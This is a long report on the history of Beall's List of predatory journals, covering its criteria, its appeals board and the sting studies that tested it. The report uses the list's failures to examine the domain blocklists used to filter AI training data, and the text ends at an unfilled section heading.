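# Beall's List: why it was withdrawn, and what its failure implies for blocklists used to filter AI training data

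## Background: predatory journals, blocklists and the filtering of training text

Beall's List was a public list of academic journals and publishers that Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, judged to be "predatory". Beall coined the term, which meant roughly that a journal took authors' money while faking or skipping the checks that scientific journals promise. Beall (2016) wrote in *Medical publishing and the threat of predatory journals* that the list was meant to help researchers avoid becoming victims of such publishers. Beall started the list in 2008 and took it down without warning in January 2017. In the years between, researchers used it to decide where to send their papers. *As the world turns*, an article on scientific publishing, notes that universities weigh publication records when they appoint and promote people. A listing could therefore also affect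 the career of anyone who had already published in that journal.

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now use similar lists to help decide which text to train on. They start with billions of web pages and discard most of them. One of the first cuts often relies on a blocklist, a list of sources to exclude, compiled by someone outside the project. Beall's List failed, at least in the sense that its only curator withdrew it. The question is how much of that failure came from Beall's particular situation and how much comes with any list of this kind.

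### Open access and the author's fee

In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to other researchers in the field before publishing it. These reviewers look for errors and advise the editor to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Readers who cannot judge a paper themselves rely on this process, though they rarely see it happen, because many journals keep the reviewers' comments private.

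Libraries traditionally paid for journals through subscriptions. Under open access, anyone can read a paper online for free, so the money has to come from somewhere else. Shen and Björk (2015) describe the main arrangements in *‘Predatory’ open access*. Some open-access journals charge nobody. Some authors put a version of a subscription article on their own web page or in a public repository. Many journals charge the author a fee for each paper they publish, called an article processing charge, and most leading subscription publishers also charge a fee to make single articles open access.

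*Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026) puts yearly spending on these fees at $0.9 billion in 2019 and $3.7 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. A single paper can cost as much as $12,850, according to *Ready to Publish?* (Shaw, 2026). Predatory journals charge far less. Shen and Björk found an average charge of $178 among journals on Beall's List.

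A journal that charges authors for publication loses the fee whenever it rejects a paper. If a journal charges $178 and receives 100 manuscripts, accepting 30 after review earns it $5,340 and requires it to organise 100 reviews. Accepting all 100 unread earns it $17,800 and requires no reviews. Beall made a version of this argument in 2012, and *A framework for systematic analysis of Open Access journals* (2013) sets it beside the reply that subscription publishers also earn their money from papers. That is fair, but subscription journals are paid by libraries and have to look good enough for them to keep buying. Journals that live on authors' fees are paid by the people who want the papers accepted, so they don't have to satisfy libraries, as *Perspectives From Authors and Editors in the Biomedical Disciplines on Predatory Journals* observes.

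The case of *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* suggests how fast the incentive can work. A respectable Canadian publisher had run the journal on subscriptions for 17 years. Shen and Björk report that investors of obscure background then bought it and introduced a $1,200 author fee, and that its output rose from 63 articles in 2013 to more than 1,000 in 2014. Still, charging authors does not make a journal dishonest. *PLOS ONE* charges them too, and at the time it published around 30,000 articles a year while checking them for scientific rigour.

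A predatory journal charges authors for peer review that it does not carry out. In 2009 Phil Davis and a colleague submitted a paper of software-generated nonsense to a journal from the publisher Bentham, which accepted it on condition that they pay $800. Shen and Björk estimated that predatory journals published 53,000 articles in 2010 and 420,000 in 2014, with about three quarters of the authors in Asia and Africa, although these figures depend on Beall's judgment of which journals were predatory. Some authors knowingly pay to publish without review because they want another line on a CV.

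The boundary between predatory and legitimate journals is harder to draw. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher, Cobey and 32 co-authors, 2019) presents a definition that 43 participants from ten countries worked out over two days of meetings and several rounds of survey questions. It lists self-interest at the expense of scholarship, along with misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency and aggressive solicitation. It leaves out the quality of peer review because the group thought outsiders currently have no way to assess it. It also omits intent to deceive, which is hard to prove. A curator therefore has to rely on outward signs, such as a clumsy website, and a poor but honest journal can show many of the same signs as a fraudulent one.

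### From web crawl to training text

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers first train a language model. Most of it usually comes from the web. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, that family's corpus is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% program code. Those web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and the usual starting point for open corpora. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus built from 245 billion raw pages, some from Common Crawl and some from commercial suppliers.

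An invented page, a post about pruning apple trees at gardenforum.example, can illustrate the steps described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023).

URL filtering comes first. A program checks only the page's address, and drops the page if the domain (the website's name) is on the blocklist or the address contains certain suspicious words. Text extraction then removes menus, advertisements and page code, leaving the post itself. Next, language identification estimates what language the post is in, and Penedo and colleagues kept only English. Quality filtering applies rules of thumb about length, repetition and the share of symbols, and many pipelines also score the text with a small trained classifier. Deduplication comes last. If forty other sites have copied the pruning advice, the aim is to keep one copy.

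Filtering and deduplication remove most of the documents collected for training. Penedo and colleagues had 48% of their original documents left after language identification, 23% after quality filtering and a little over a tenth at the end. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents, which filtering cut to 38.7 billion and deduplication to 9.7 billion. A stricter filter gives cleaner text but less of it.

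The blocklist accounts for a small part of these losses, but it runs early and rejects whole domains. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-stage pipeline that applies the UT1 blocklist near the start. UT1 is a set of website lists, sorted by category, that Université Toulouse Capitole publishes for filtering internet access. A domain in any of its categories faces "unconditional rejection prior to any content-based analysis". In a sample of 10,000 Common Crawl files, this removed 0.26% of the text. Later stages can cut bad lines out of a page and keep the rest, but the blocklist removes every page on a listed domain before those stages run.

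The blocklist is applied early mostly to save computing, since looking up an address takes almost none, while extracting and scoring text takes a good deal. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German language model, gives this reason for discarding as much as possible in the early stages of its own filtering. The order varies: *FineWeb2* (2025), on a multilingual corpus, applies the blocklist before text extraction, whereas the *Olmo 3* pipeline extracts text first and then applies the blocklist as its first filter. In either order, the blocklist removes the post about apple trees because its domain is listed, before any person or program has assessed the post, and no later step can restore it.

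### Banned words, banned domains, banned venues

Blocklists differ in what they name. A list of banned words removes any page that contains one of them, so a list that includes "nude" could remove a museum's page about nineteenth-century painting. A list of banned domains removes whole websites. Listing gardenforum.example because spammers once flooded it would also remove the forum's pruning advice. A list of banned venues removes all scientific papers from the journals, conferences or publishers it names. Listing an imaginary *Journal of River Studies* would remove a careful ten-year record of floods along with the journal's bad papers.

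Beall's List, like a domain blocklist, judged a text by where it appeared. Word lists check the text itself, but Penedo and colleagues chose to filter adult material by address alone. They did so because word lists applied to page content had removed legal and medical pages, and because trained classifiers tended to remove too much text from minorities.

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a study of the research literature on deepfakes, excluded 206 of 5,271 records because they came from outlets on a list of predatory or non-peer-reviewed journals. A filter for AI training data would use a blocklist in the same way. Both need to recognise venues reliably, which is difficult. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) compared references in 167,727 submissions to the preprint server arXiv with several lists of suspected predatory journals. Of the references first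 labelled predatory, 19.6% had been matched by name to evidence about a different venue.

An allowlist, the reverse of a blocklist, admits only the sources on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found both approaches. BERT, an early model, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. For the later model BLOOM, organisers held events with language-technology communities to list domains worth crawling. Curators can make an allowlist without accusing anyone, but it also leaves out every good source they never came across.

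### How a mostly correct list removes good text

A false exclusion is a source or document that a list removes even though it does not fit the list's own definition of what should be removed. A missed inclusion is one that fits the definition but is not removed. Neither term depends on the quality of the text. Penedo and colleagues, for example, deliberately blocked Wikipedia and arXiv because they expected others to combine their corpus with separate copies of those sources. These were not false exclusions, even though the text was excellent. The definition of a predatory journal is disputed, so any count of false exclusions depends on which definition is used.

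The number of entries on a blocklist may not show how much good text the list removes. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a curator has listed 1,000 domains as spam, 950 of them correctly.

| Domains | Number of domains | Pages on each | Total pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Listed, and really spam | 950 | 200 | 190,000 |
| Listed, but not spam (false exclusion) | 50 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
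| Spam, but not listed (missed inclusion) | 250 | 200 | 50,000 |

The list is right about 95% of its entries, but the fifty wrongly listed sites are large, so 300,000 of the 490,000 pages it removes, or 61%, are good text. It also misses about a fifth of the spam domains. In a corpus with 50 million good pages, losing 300,000 removes only 0.6% of them, which is probably too little to change a model's test scores, but those pages are everything the fifty sites published.

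Penedo and colleagues found fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains among the about 4.6 million entries in the blocklist they used. These domains included blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, and they accounted for a significant portion of what the list removed.

A single overall removal rate can also mislead by hiding differences between groups. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a widely used list of banned words over samples of English web pages, it removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The list's makers presumably intended some of those removals, so the gap does not measure error.

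Wrongful omissions from a blocklist are harder to count, because nobody has a complete register of what should be on it. Grudniewicz and colleagues note that when a journal is absent from a list, an outsider cannot tell whether the curator examined and cleared it or never looked at it. They also found journals that were on a list of legitimate journals and a list of predatory ones at the same time.

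### Four faults to look for

This report compares Beall's List with the blocklists in training pipelines on four possible faults. One is unaccountable curation, where a single person or body decides what goes on the list and nobody outside can see the reasons for an entry or overrule it. It is usually clear whom to ask about a journal list, but responsibility for filtering a training corpus is split between whoever compiled the blocklist and whoever chose to apply it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts.

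Blocklists can also exclude legitimate sources by mistake. Any list long enough to be useful will contain some errors, so an assessment needs to establish how many there are, how much text they remove, and whether they affect particular kinds of author or site more than others.

A list may also lack a working appeal process. A curator can accept complaints and still offer little remedy, for instance if the complainant cannot learn the reason for the listing, or if the person who made the decision also hears the complaint. The owner of gardenforum.example may not even know that a corpus has excluded the site.

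The remaining fault is that the list depends on one maintainer. When that person stops, the list may disappear, or people may keep using copies that nobody corrects.

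## 2008 to 2016: how Beall made the list and heard appeals

In 2008 Beall, then an assistant professor working towards tenure, began to get ungrammatical emails from open-access publishers he had never heard of. Some invited him to write for new journals in library science, his own field. He told the publishing consultant Esposito (2016) in an email interview that he printed the messages and kept them in a blue folder. In *What I learned from predatory publishers* (2017), Beall attributed his decision to list the publishers to a librarian's habit of organising and sharing new information.

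Beall posted a short list of suspicious publishers on Posterous, a blogging platform. *The Dark Side of Publishing* (Butler, 2013) dates the first published list to 2010, about two years after the first emails. His term "predatory" also dates from 2010, when he used it in an article accusing these publishers of existing to "exploit the author-pays, Open-Access model for their own profit". In January 2012 he launched a dedicated blog, Scholarly Open Access, where the list carried the cautious heading "potential, possible, or probable predatory scholarly open-access publishers". He updated the list continuously and announced a total once a year.

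| Annual release | Publishers on the list |
|---|---:|
| 2011 | 18 |
| 2012 | 23 |
| 2013 | 225 |
| 2014 | 477 |
| 2015 | 693 |
| 2016 | 923 |
| 2017 | 1,155 |

These are Beall's own counts. INSEAD, a business school, reproduced the first four on its website. In *Beall's List of Predatory Publishers 2017*, Beall (2017) reported 1,155 publishers on 3 January 2017, 232 more than in January 2016. The 923 figure sometimes given for December 2016 is therefore the January 2016 total, which was almost a year out of date by then.

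One entry could cover many journals. The 18 publishers on the list in 2011 issued 1,328 journals between them. Beall also kept a separate list of standalone journals, which grew from 126 in 2013 to 1,294 in January 2017. In 2015 he added two smaller lists. One covered companies selling fake impact factors (an impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles). The other covered "hijacked" journals, whose names fraudsters had copied onto counterfeit websites.

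The number of listed publishers rose almost tenfold between the 2012 and 2013 releases. Beall told Butler that predatory publishers "really exploded" in 2012. He may well have been right, but the list's growth is a poor measure of the growth of predatory publishing, because the count also depended on how hard he looked and how many people helped him. Researchers regularly wrote to him about bad experiences with journals, and in the 2017 release he thanked readers who had forwarded spam or sent him their own analyses of a publisher.

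In 2013 Beall estimated that he spent 20 to 25 hours a week on the list, on top of his day job. During 2016 his two main lists grew by 644 entries. If he was still working the same hours, he had about two hours for each new entry, assuming he spent no time rechecking old entries, writing blog posts or answering complaints.

### The criteria

Beall published lists for about two years before he first posted his criteria, in August 2012. A second edition followed that November and a third on 1 January 2015. *Criteria for Determining Predatory Open-Access Publishers* (Beall, 2015) sets out 28 practices of predatory publishers under the headings of staff, business management, integrity and "other". It then gives 26 signs of poor standards, which authors should consider but which "do not equal predatory criteria".

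Many of the 28 practices are forms of lying, which a publisher's lack of money does not explain. A publisher might claim that a respected index covers its journals when it doesn't, invent editorial board members, or list real scholars on the board without asking them. It might advertise a fake impact factor, or call a journal "Swiss" when nobody involved has any connection with Switzerland. It might also accept a paper and then bill the author for a fee it had never mentioned.

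Other practices on the same list are to be expected from a publisher short of money, staff or experience. They include having no plan to preserve articles if the journal closes, doing little or no copyediting, having only two or three board members, and drawing the board from one part of the world. Suppose that three hydrologists at a provincial university run the imaginary *Journal of River Studies*, with no copyeditor and no archiving contract. The journal would match four of the 28 practices, although its editors had deceived nobody.

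Beall included misspellings and grammatical errors on a publisher's website among the 26 lesser signs, along with the use of free email addresses such as Gmail. He therefore did not formally treat bad English as predatory, although the item on copyediting could apply to errors in the papers themselves. In *Beyond Beall's List* (2015), the librarians Monica Berger and Jill Cirasella called the criteria an excellent starting point but objected that imperfect English does not make a journal predatory.

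Laine and Winker made a similar complaint about journals in poorer countries in *Identifying predatory or pseudo-journals* (2017), guidance from the World Association of Medical Editors. They noted two items that such journals often match: a board with little geographical diversity, and absence from the standard directories of periodicals. The first is one of Beall's 28 practices, but the second is only one of his lesser signs, so the criticism is a little too harsh on that point.

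Beall's division of the items is hard to defend, though. Evidence that a publisher "does not really conduct a bona fide peer review" is among the lesser signs, so on paper it does not count as predatory, while an editorial board with no women on it does. Yet fake peer review was the main thing researchers needed warning about. The document looks more like a collection of things Beall had noticed over the years than a definition. He cited two documents from the Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises journals on good conduct, but *After Beall's 'List of predatory publishers'* points out that he never showed which criterion came from which part of them.

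Beall set no minimum number of practices that a publisher had to match. The evaluator had to determine whether the publisher committed "any of the following practices", and then consider other credible evidence, "back-channel" feedback from authors, and any reply from the publisher. Beall also gave the practices no weights, so formally a missing archiving plan counted as much as an invented editor.

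In practice Beall judged each case himself. He told Esposito that most were "easy and obvious", such as a journal that promises peer review within a week and lies about its impact factor. The harder cases depended on his judgment. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Why Beall's blacklist of predatory journals died* (2017), he said "I made the decisions" and called the assessment subjective.

Because there was no threshold to meet, a great deal depended on what Beall suspected at the outset. He admitted to Butler that he was more suspicious of a new publisher from Nigeria than of one from, for example, the Vatican, though he said he tried to be fair. Rick Anderson, a library dean at the University of Utah, told Butler that the criteria made a lot of sense and left room to distinguish exploitative publishers from sloppy ones. The criteria did allow that distinction, but the list did not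 show which kind Beall thought each publisher was.

### The Watchlist

For a time, Beall kept borderline cases on a separate list, the Watchlist. He recalled soon realizing that users saw little difference between the two lists, and that being on the Watchlist was essentially the same as being on the main one.

Without a Watchlist, Beall had to either list a borderline publisher or leave it off. He once listed a set of journals from Hindawi, a large publisher based in Cairo, because he was concerned about their editorial process. He later reviewed them again and removed them. "It was always a borderline case," he told Butler.

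The words "potential, possible, or probable" in the heading were the only qualification left, and many users ignored that too. Universities adopted the list as an official blacklist, and many refused to give academic credit for papers in listed journals. Beall had encouraged this use. In 2016 he told Esposito that the list saved researchers time because they could check whether a publisher was on it and, if so, "immediately remove it from consideration". He later complained that journal lists make evaluation "simple and binary".

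### What Beall published and what he kept private

Anyone could read the names on the list and, from August 2012, the criteria. Beall also wrote blog posts about some of the publishers. In December 2016, for instance, he wrote that the Institute of Research Advances, in Chandigarh, India, was one person's business posing as an institute and that each of its four journals had a fake impact factor, claims that readers could check for themselves.

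If a publisher had no post of this kind, the list gave only its name. Laine and Winker note that Beall did not say which criteria a particular journal had met. A reader commenting on Esposito's interview added that the entries were undated, so nobody could tell whether Beall had examined a publisher a month or four years earlier.

Beall told The Chronicle of Higher Education that he did not disclose why he had listed a particular publisher because much of his evidence came from researchers who were afraid of reprisals. One of his informants, a researcher in Australia, had evidence that a publisher was misrepresenting who sat on its editorial boards, and asked to stay anonymous.

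However, much of the evidence did not come from informants who needed protection. It included two journals using the same ISSN (a number meant to identify a single journal), an American address for a journal run from India, and copied passages found by plagiarism software. Beall could have put the number of the relevant criterion next to each name without exposing anyone. Critics who called the list opaque were right about the individual entries, but Beall did publish his criteria.

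The missing reasons also made a listing harder to contest. Beall recalled that publishers often sent him analyses of themselves against his criteria, and that every analysis found the publisher met none of them. He took this as a sign that the publishers were shameless, and no doubt many were, but a publisher that has not been told what it did wrong can do little except deny all 28 practices one by one.

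### The appeals board

At first, a publisher that wanted to come off the list had to persuade Beall. Critics told Butler that Beall relied heavily on publishers' websites and rarely talked to the publishers. Beall replied that many publishers never answered.

In February 2013, news broke that a listed publisher, the Canadian Center of Science and Education, was threatening to sue Beall. About two weeks later, he announced an appeals process. Barnaby Hughes, who served on the appeals board from March 2013 until November 2016, believes the threat was the immediate cause. His *Peer-reviewing the Publishers* (2017) goes through every appeal that Beall sent to the board. It is one member's account, based mostly on his own emails, and does not name the publishers.

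A publisher appealed by emailing Beall its reasons. Beall forwarded the email to the board, often with some of the evidence he held. The members looked at the publisher's website and conduct, and each recommended keeping or removing the entry. Beall then decided. A publisher could appeal once every 60 days.

Beall had planned for three members, but four people applied and he took them all. They were a mixture of researchers, editors and publishers. When one resigned in 2014, an academic librarian took his place. The publishers never learned who the members were. Beall wanted them to "be like peer-reviewers", and Hughes saw the job the same way.

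The table gives all nineteen appeals. "Keep" and "remove" refer to the publisher's entry on the list, and the last column is empty where Beall's decision is unknown.

| Beall forwarded it | Who appealed | Recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2013 | Eastern European publisher of 16 journals | Remove (two members) | |
| 15 April 2013 | "American" journal based in India | Keep (unanimous) | |
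| 14 May 2013 | South Asian science publisher | Not predatory, but keep an eye on it (two members) | |
| 20 June 2013 | New Indian publisher | Not predatory (two members) | |
| 20 June 2013 | Filipino publisher | Probably predatory | |
| 16 August 2013 | "American" journal registered in Delaware | Keep (Hughes) | |
| 27 September 2013 | American publisher | Keep (unanimous) | Stayed on |
| 30 December 2013 | Publisher in the United Arab Emirates with over 60 journals | Keep (unanimous) | |
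| 4 April 2014 | Publisher registered in Switzerland | Keep for now (Hughes) | Stayed on |
| 13 May 2014 | African publisher of over 100 journals | Keep | |
| 8 September 2014 | Publisher in Silicon Valley | Keep | |
| 11 August 2015 | Canadian science publisher | Keep (all except Hughes, who answered late) | Stayed on |
| 6 October 2015 | Publisher registered in Switzerland, second appeal | Remove (two), remove but list one journal (one), keep (one) | Removed |
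| 9 October 2015 | Publisher threatening legal action | Keep (unanimous) | |
| 11 November 2015 | Publisher that charged authors but was not open access | Keep (unanimous) | |
| 18 January 2016 | Canadian publisher of one journal | Keep (all except Hughes) | |
| 18 January 2016 | Single journal, through its lawyer | Not reported | |
| 23 February 2016 | Publisher of pseudoscience | Keep (one member) | |
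| 6 July 2016 | British publisher | Keep (three members) | |

In fourteen of the nineteen cases, most or all of the recommendations Hughes reports were to keep the entry. Many of these decisions look sound. The Filipino publisher had a bogus impact factor and let escort services advertise on its website. The "American" journal from Delaware named Tony Montana, the gangster in the film *Scarface*, as editor of its section for Arabic publications. The publisher in Silicon Valley had accepted one of the fake papers that a journalist sent to open-access journals in 2013, and did not mention this in its appeal.

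Other listings fit the idea of a predatory journal less well. Beall supported the first listing with four emails from academics, who complained mainly about the publisher's conferences. Its journals did not charge authors, so they could hardly have been exploiting the author-pays model. In May 2014 the board found no major problems with the African publisher but recommended keeping it on the list because the scholarship was poor. Only a year earlier, Hughes and a colleague had judged the South Asian publisher "just new and inexperienced", and therefore not predatory.

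The board split over the same question in January 2016. Hughes thought that the small Canadian publisher was low-quality but not predatory, and that it gave African and Asian scholars a cheap way to publish in a Western journal. His colleagues wanted to keep it on the list, and one pointed out that a member of its editorial board had been dead for four years. If poor quality is not enough to make a publisher predatory, the African publisher probably should not have been listed, but the board kept it on the list.

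Hughes concedes that the members' judgments could be subjective. He adds that they were no more subjective than those of ordinary peer reviewers, though they affected far more people. The comparison is generous to the board, because an author rejected by one journal can try another, while a publisher on Beall's List had nowhere else to appeal.

### Delays and missing evidence

Nineteen appeals in more than three years is a small number compared with the 2,449 publishers and standalone journals on the two main lists in January 2017. Some publishers never appealed, including OMICS, which threatened in 2013 to sue Beall for $1 billion. But the board saw only the appeals that Beall forwarded, and he did not forward every appeal promptly.

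No appeal reached the board between September 2014 and August 2015. When Hughes asked in June 2015 whether any were coming, Beall said he might have one soon and was having trouble "keeping up with everything". The publisher whose appeal arrived on 9 October 2015 claimed to have sent it four months earlier. The lawyer in the January 2016 case said his client had tried to reach Beall twice in May 2015. If both accounts are true, the appeals were in Beall's inbox during or just after the months when the board received none. By the time the board heard from them, one had made a legal threat and the other had hired the lawyer.

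Beall also chose which evidence the members saw. The clearest example is the publisher registered in Switzerland, the only one to appeal twice. Hughes calls it a "Chinese" publisher, in quotation marks, and says that Beall had blogged about it and listed it a few months before its first appeal, and that the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association had just investigated it.

Beall announced on 18 February 2014 that he had added MDPI, a large open-access publisher based in Basel, to his list. His post was headed "Chinese Publisher MDPI Added to List of Questionable Publishers". He accused MDPI of publishing hundreds of lightly reviewed articles and of naming Nobel laureates as board members without their knowledge. That April, the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association announced that it had investigated MDPI and was satisfied that the publisher met its membership standards.

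MDPI's first appeal was an eight-page reply to each of Beall's criteria. Hughes was disappointed that it did not address the specific charges in the blog post, and he recommended keeping MDPI on the list "pending further information". He also knew of the association's verdict, but the association had given no reasons for it.

MDPI's second appeal, in October 2015, had thirteen pages on the criteria and three answering the board's earlier comments. This time MDPI responded to the blog post, and Hughes found its reply detailed and generally convincing. He could also tell from the reply that Beall had not given the board all the relevant documents he had received. MDPI objected that Hughes's earlier recommendation had presumed guilt, and Hughes agrees in his account. He and one colleague now wanted the publisher removed from the list. A third member suggested removing it but listing its journal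 with the most retractions, and the fourth wanted no change.

Beall took MDPI off the list that month, about twenty months after adding it. He doesn't seem to have been persuaded, since in December 2015 he was still writing that MDPI treated peer review as a perfunctory step before taking authors' money. He also recalled that MDPI had tried to wear down his university by sending its chancellor and other officials numerous emails about him. Those emails may have contributed to the removal, along with the appeal.

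Publishers could appeal, at least from March 2013 onwards, and MDPI did so successfully. But Beall, who had listed the publishers, also received their complaints, picked the judges, chose what to show them and made the final decision. Publishers often did not know what they had to answer, and in MDPI's first appeal at least one judge expected it to prove its innocence. This process offered little remedy to an honest publisher with a small staff.

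By 2016 the board was also becoming less active. Hughes was finishing a degree in librarianship and did not comment on the last two appeals. He sent Beall a letter of resignation on 17 November and got no reply. A few months later he found that the blog was gone.

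## 2013 to 2018: how accurate the labels were

A subjective process can still produce mostly correct labels. Beall's labels are hard to check because peer review happens in private and there is no agreed register of predatory journals to compare them with. Between 2013 and 2018, a journalist and several groups of researchers tested the list indirectly. Some sent fake submissions to journals on and off the list. Others applied Beall's criteria to respected journals, or looked up what he had published about each entry.

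### A fake cancer paper

Science published *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* in October 2013. In it, the journalist John Bohannon described writing a fake paper about a lichen chemical that supposedly stopped cancer cells from growing. He made the mistakes easy to spot. The paper claimed that the effect grew with the dose, but its graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells were exposed to alcohol, which is toxic to cells, and the untreated ones were not. In a second experiment, on radiotherapy, the comparison cells received no radiation. Bohannon used a computer program to swap in different molecules, lichens and cancer cells, which produced hundreds of versions with the same faulty science, and he gave them invented authors at invented African institutions.

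Bohannon took his targets from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), the best-known allowlist of open-access journals, and from Beall's List as it stood on 4 October 2012, when it named 181 publishers. After dropping publishers that had no suitable journal in English or did not charge the usual fee on acceptance, he had 304 left: 167 only in the DOAJ, 121 only on Beall's List and 16 on both. He sent one paper to each publisher, choosing the journal that best fitted the subject. If a reviewer noticed the scientific problems, he sent back a version with more photographs of lichens and the same errors.

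157 journals accepted the paper and 98 rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering it when Bohannon's article went to press. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's List accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ.

Bohannon concluded that Beall was "good at spotting publishers with poor quality control". The gap between the two groups supports this conclusion, but the DOAJ journals did badly enough to be a weak standard of comparison. A reader who evidently worked on Web of Science, a more selective index, gave a better comparison in the comments on an article by Phil Davis. That index included 39 of the journals that had reached a decision, and only three of those 39 had accepted the paper.

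Davis, who had caught Bentham with a nonsense paper in 2009, judged Beall more harshly. Although 82% of the listed publishers accepted the sting paper, 18% rejected it. Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) that Beall was therefore "falsely accusing nearly one in five" on appearances alone. He asked Beall not to list publishers until he had evidence of wrongdoing.

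### What the 18% can measure

Davis had a point about evidence, but the 18% is not an error rate for the list. It rests on few cases, because Bohannon targeted at most 137 listed publishers, and no more than about 25 of them can have rejected the paper. He also judged each publisher by a single journal. Medknow, an Indian publisher in the test, had more than 270 journals, and the one he tried accepted the paper. A publisher of that size could easily run both careful and careless journals, and the result would then depend on which one suited a paper about lichens.

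A rejection also does not prove that anyone reviewed the paper honestly. Science reports that 70% of the 106 journals that showed some sign of review accepted the paper, which leaves about 32 rejections after review. The other 66 or so rejections came without any sign of review. Many of those editors had probably read the paper and seen that it was hopeless, which is good practice. But some may have rejected it because it was off the journal's subject or because the author's university did not seem to exist. Reviewers commented on the scientific problems in only 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. So at most 20 of the 98 rejections followed a review that had caught the errors. These totals cover all the publishers, whether or not they were on Beall's list.

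The true share of wrongly listed publishers could be higher or lower than 18%. A publisher can reject one bad paper and still belong on the list, for instance because it advertises a fake impact factor or bills authors for fees it never mentioned. Some of the 82% that accepted the paper may not have belonged there. Journals published by Elsevier, Sage and Kobe University also accepted it, and few people would call those publishers predatory. The Sage journal sent an invoice for $3,100 without asking for any change to the science.

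The sting also provides no direct evidence about the publishers Beall listed later. Bohannon copied down 181 publishers from the list, and Beall had added more than 970 others by January 2017.

Bohannon's figures show that Beall's list and the DOAJ disagreed about some publishers. Of the 181 publishers Beall had listed, 35 had at least one journal in the DOAJ. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, called Beall's work extremely valuable but thought him "a little bit too trigger-happy".

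### An invented editor

The second test avoided some of these problems. In 2015 four researchers invented a scholar named Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud") and applied on her behalf to join the editorial boards of 360 journals. *Predatory journals recruit fake editor* (Sorokowski and Pisanski, 2017) describes a CV that should have ruled her out. She had no journal articles and no experience as a reviewer or editor, and the publishers of her books did not exist.

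Two postgraduates who did not know the study's purpose chose 120 journals from each of Beall's List, the DOAJ and Journal Citation Reports, an index of journals with official impact factors. All the journals were in English and matched Szust's supposed interests. The researchers sent almost identical applications, did not write again to journals that didn't answer, and tracked responses for six months. They counted a journal as accepting her only if it said so explicitly or put her name on its website. They counted any attempt to check her qualifications, such as sending her a manuscript to review, as a rejection.

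Forty journals on Beall's List appointed Szust as an editor, compared with eight in the DOAJ and none in Journal Citation Reports. The table compares these results with Bohannon's. Its last row leaves out journals that never responded to Szust.

| | Beall's List | DOAJ | Journal Citation Reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publishers accepting the fake paper, among those that decided | 82% | 45% | Not tested |
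| Journals appointing the fake editor | 40 of 120 (33%) | 8 of 120 (7%) | 0 of 120 |
| Journals appointing her, among those that responded | 40 of 55 (73%) | 8 of 53 (15%) | 0 of 48 |

The 33% does not show how many of the other listed journals behaved well. Sixty-five never responded, which could mean that a sensible editor ignored her or that nobody reads the inbox. Only 15 responded without offering her a position, and Sorokowski and Pisanski acknowledge that some of these acted honourably.

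Many of the acceptances look worse than careless. Four journals immediately made Szust editor-in-chief. At least a dozen required or strongly encouraged some form of payment or profit in connection with the appointment. One asked for a $750 subscription, later reduced to "ONLY $650", and another publisher proposed that she organise a conference and keep 40% of the profits. This behaviour is much closer to what people mean by "predatory" than accepting a bad paper, which a tired reviewer might do by accident.

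The test also identified journals that Beall may have missed. Six of the eight DOAJ journals that appointed Szust were still in the directory in March 2017, and none of the six had been on his list.

Szust's application tested how journals choose editors, so it is only indirect evidence of how they treat papers. Still, two different tests found that listed journals behaved much worse than the journals they were compared with. Beall's label was therefore informative about the listed journals as a group, though it is less clear how informative it was about any one of them.

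### Respected journals that met the criteria

Olivarez and colleagues (2018), in *Format Aside*, checked whether Beall's criteria would pick out journals that nobody suspected. They used the library and information science section of Journal Citation Reports, which came to 81 journals after they removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Very few were open access.

Three academic librarians spent a week rating the journals separately. They used Beall's main criteria, of which they counted 27, and left out his lesser signs of poor standards. They had no instructions beyond Beall's wording and could not discuss what it meant. A journal counted as meeting a criterion if at least two of the three said it did.

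Forty-five of the 81 journals met at least one criterion. Twenty-seven met exactly one, and four met seven or more. The most common problem, which the raters found at 22 journals, was having no policy for preserving articles if the journal closed. Seventeen did not name an individual editor, and 12 had little geographical diversity on their boards. All 45 journals were at least ten years old.

None of the 81 met any of Beall's integrity criteria, which include fake impact factors and misleading claims about a journal's origin. Those criteria seem to separate deceptive journals from respectable ones quite well. His criteria about staff and business management often do not, because they also describe ordinary journals that are a little old-fashioned or poorly documented.

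All three raters agreed 87.5% of the time, but most of the decisions were easy. The journals met a criterion in only 98 of nearly 2,200 combinations of journal and criterion, or fewer than one in twenty, so the raters could agree most of the time by answering "no". They were unanimous 98% of the time on integrity and 76% on editors and staff, but only 60% on the preservation policy, the criterion that the most journals met. Two experienced librarians following Beall's wording could easily disagree about whether a journal met a criterion.

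The raters in this study showed that the published criteria could not have kept good journals off the list by themselves. That depended on Beall applying them sensibly, and the study did not test his judgment. Tsigaris and Teixeira da Silva (2019), in *Did the Research Faculty at a Small Canadian Business School Publish in “Predatory” Venues?*, nevertheless treat the 45 journals as evidence of a very high rate of false positives. That would follow if Beall had listed every journal that met a criterion, as his instructions allowed, but he used his own judgment.

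### Listings with no published case

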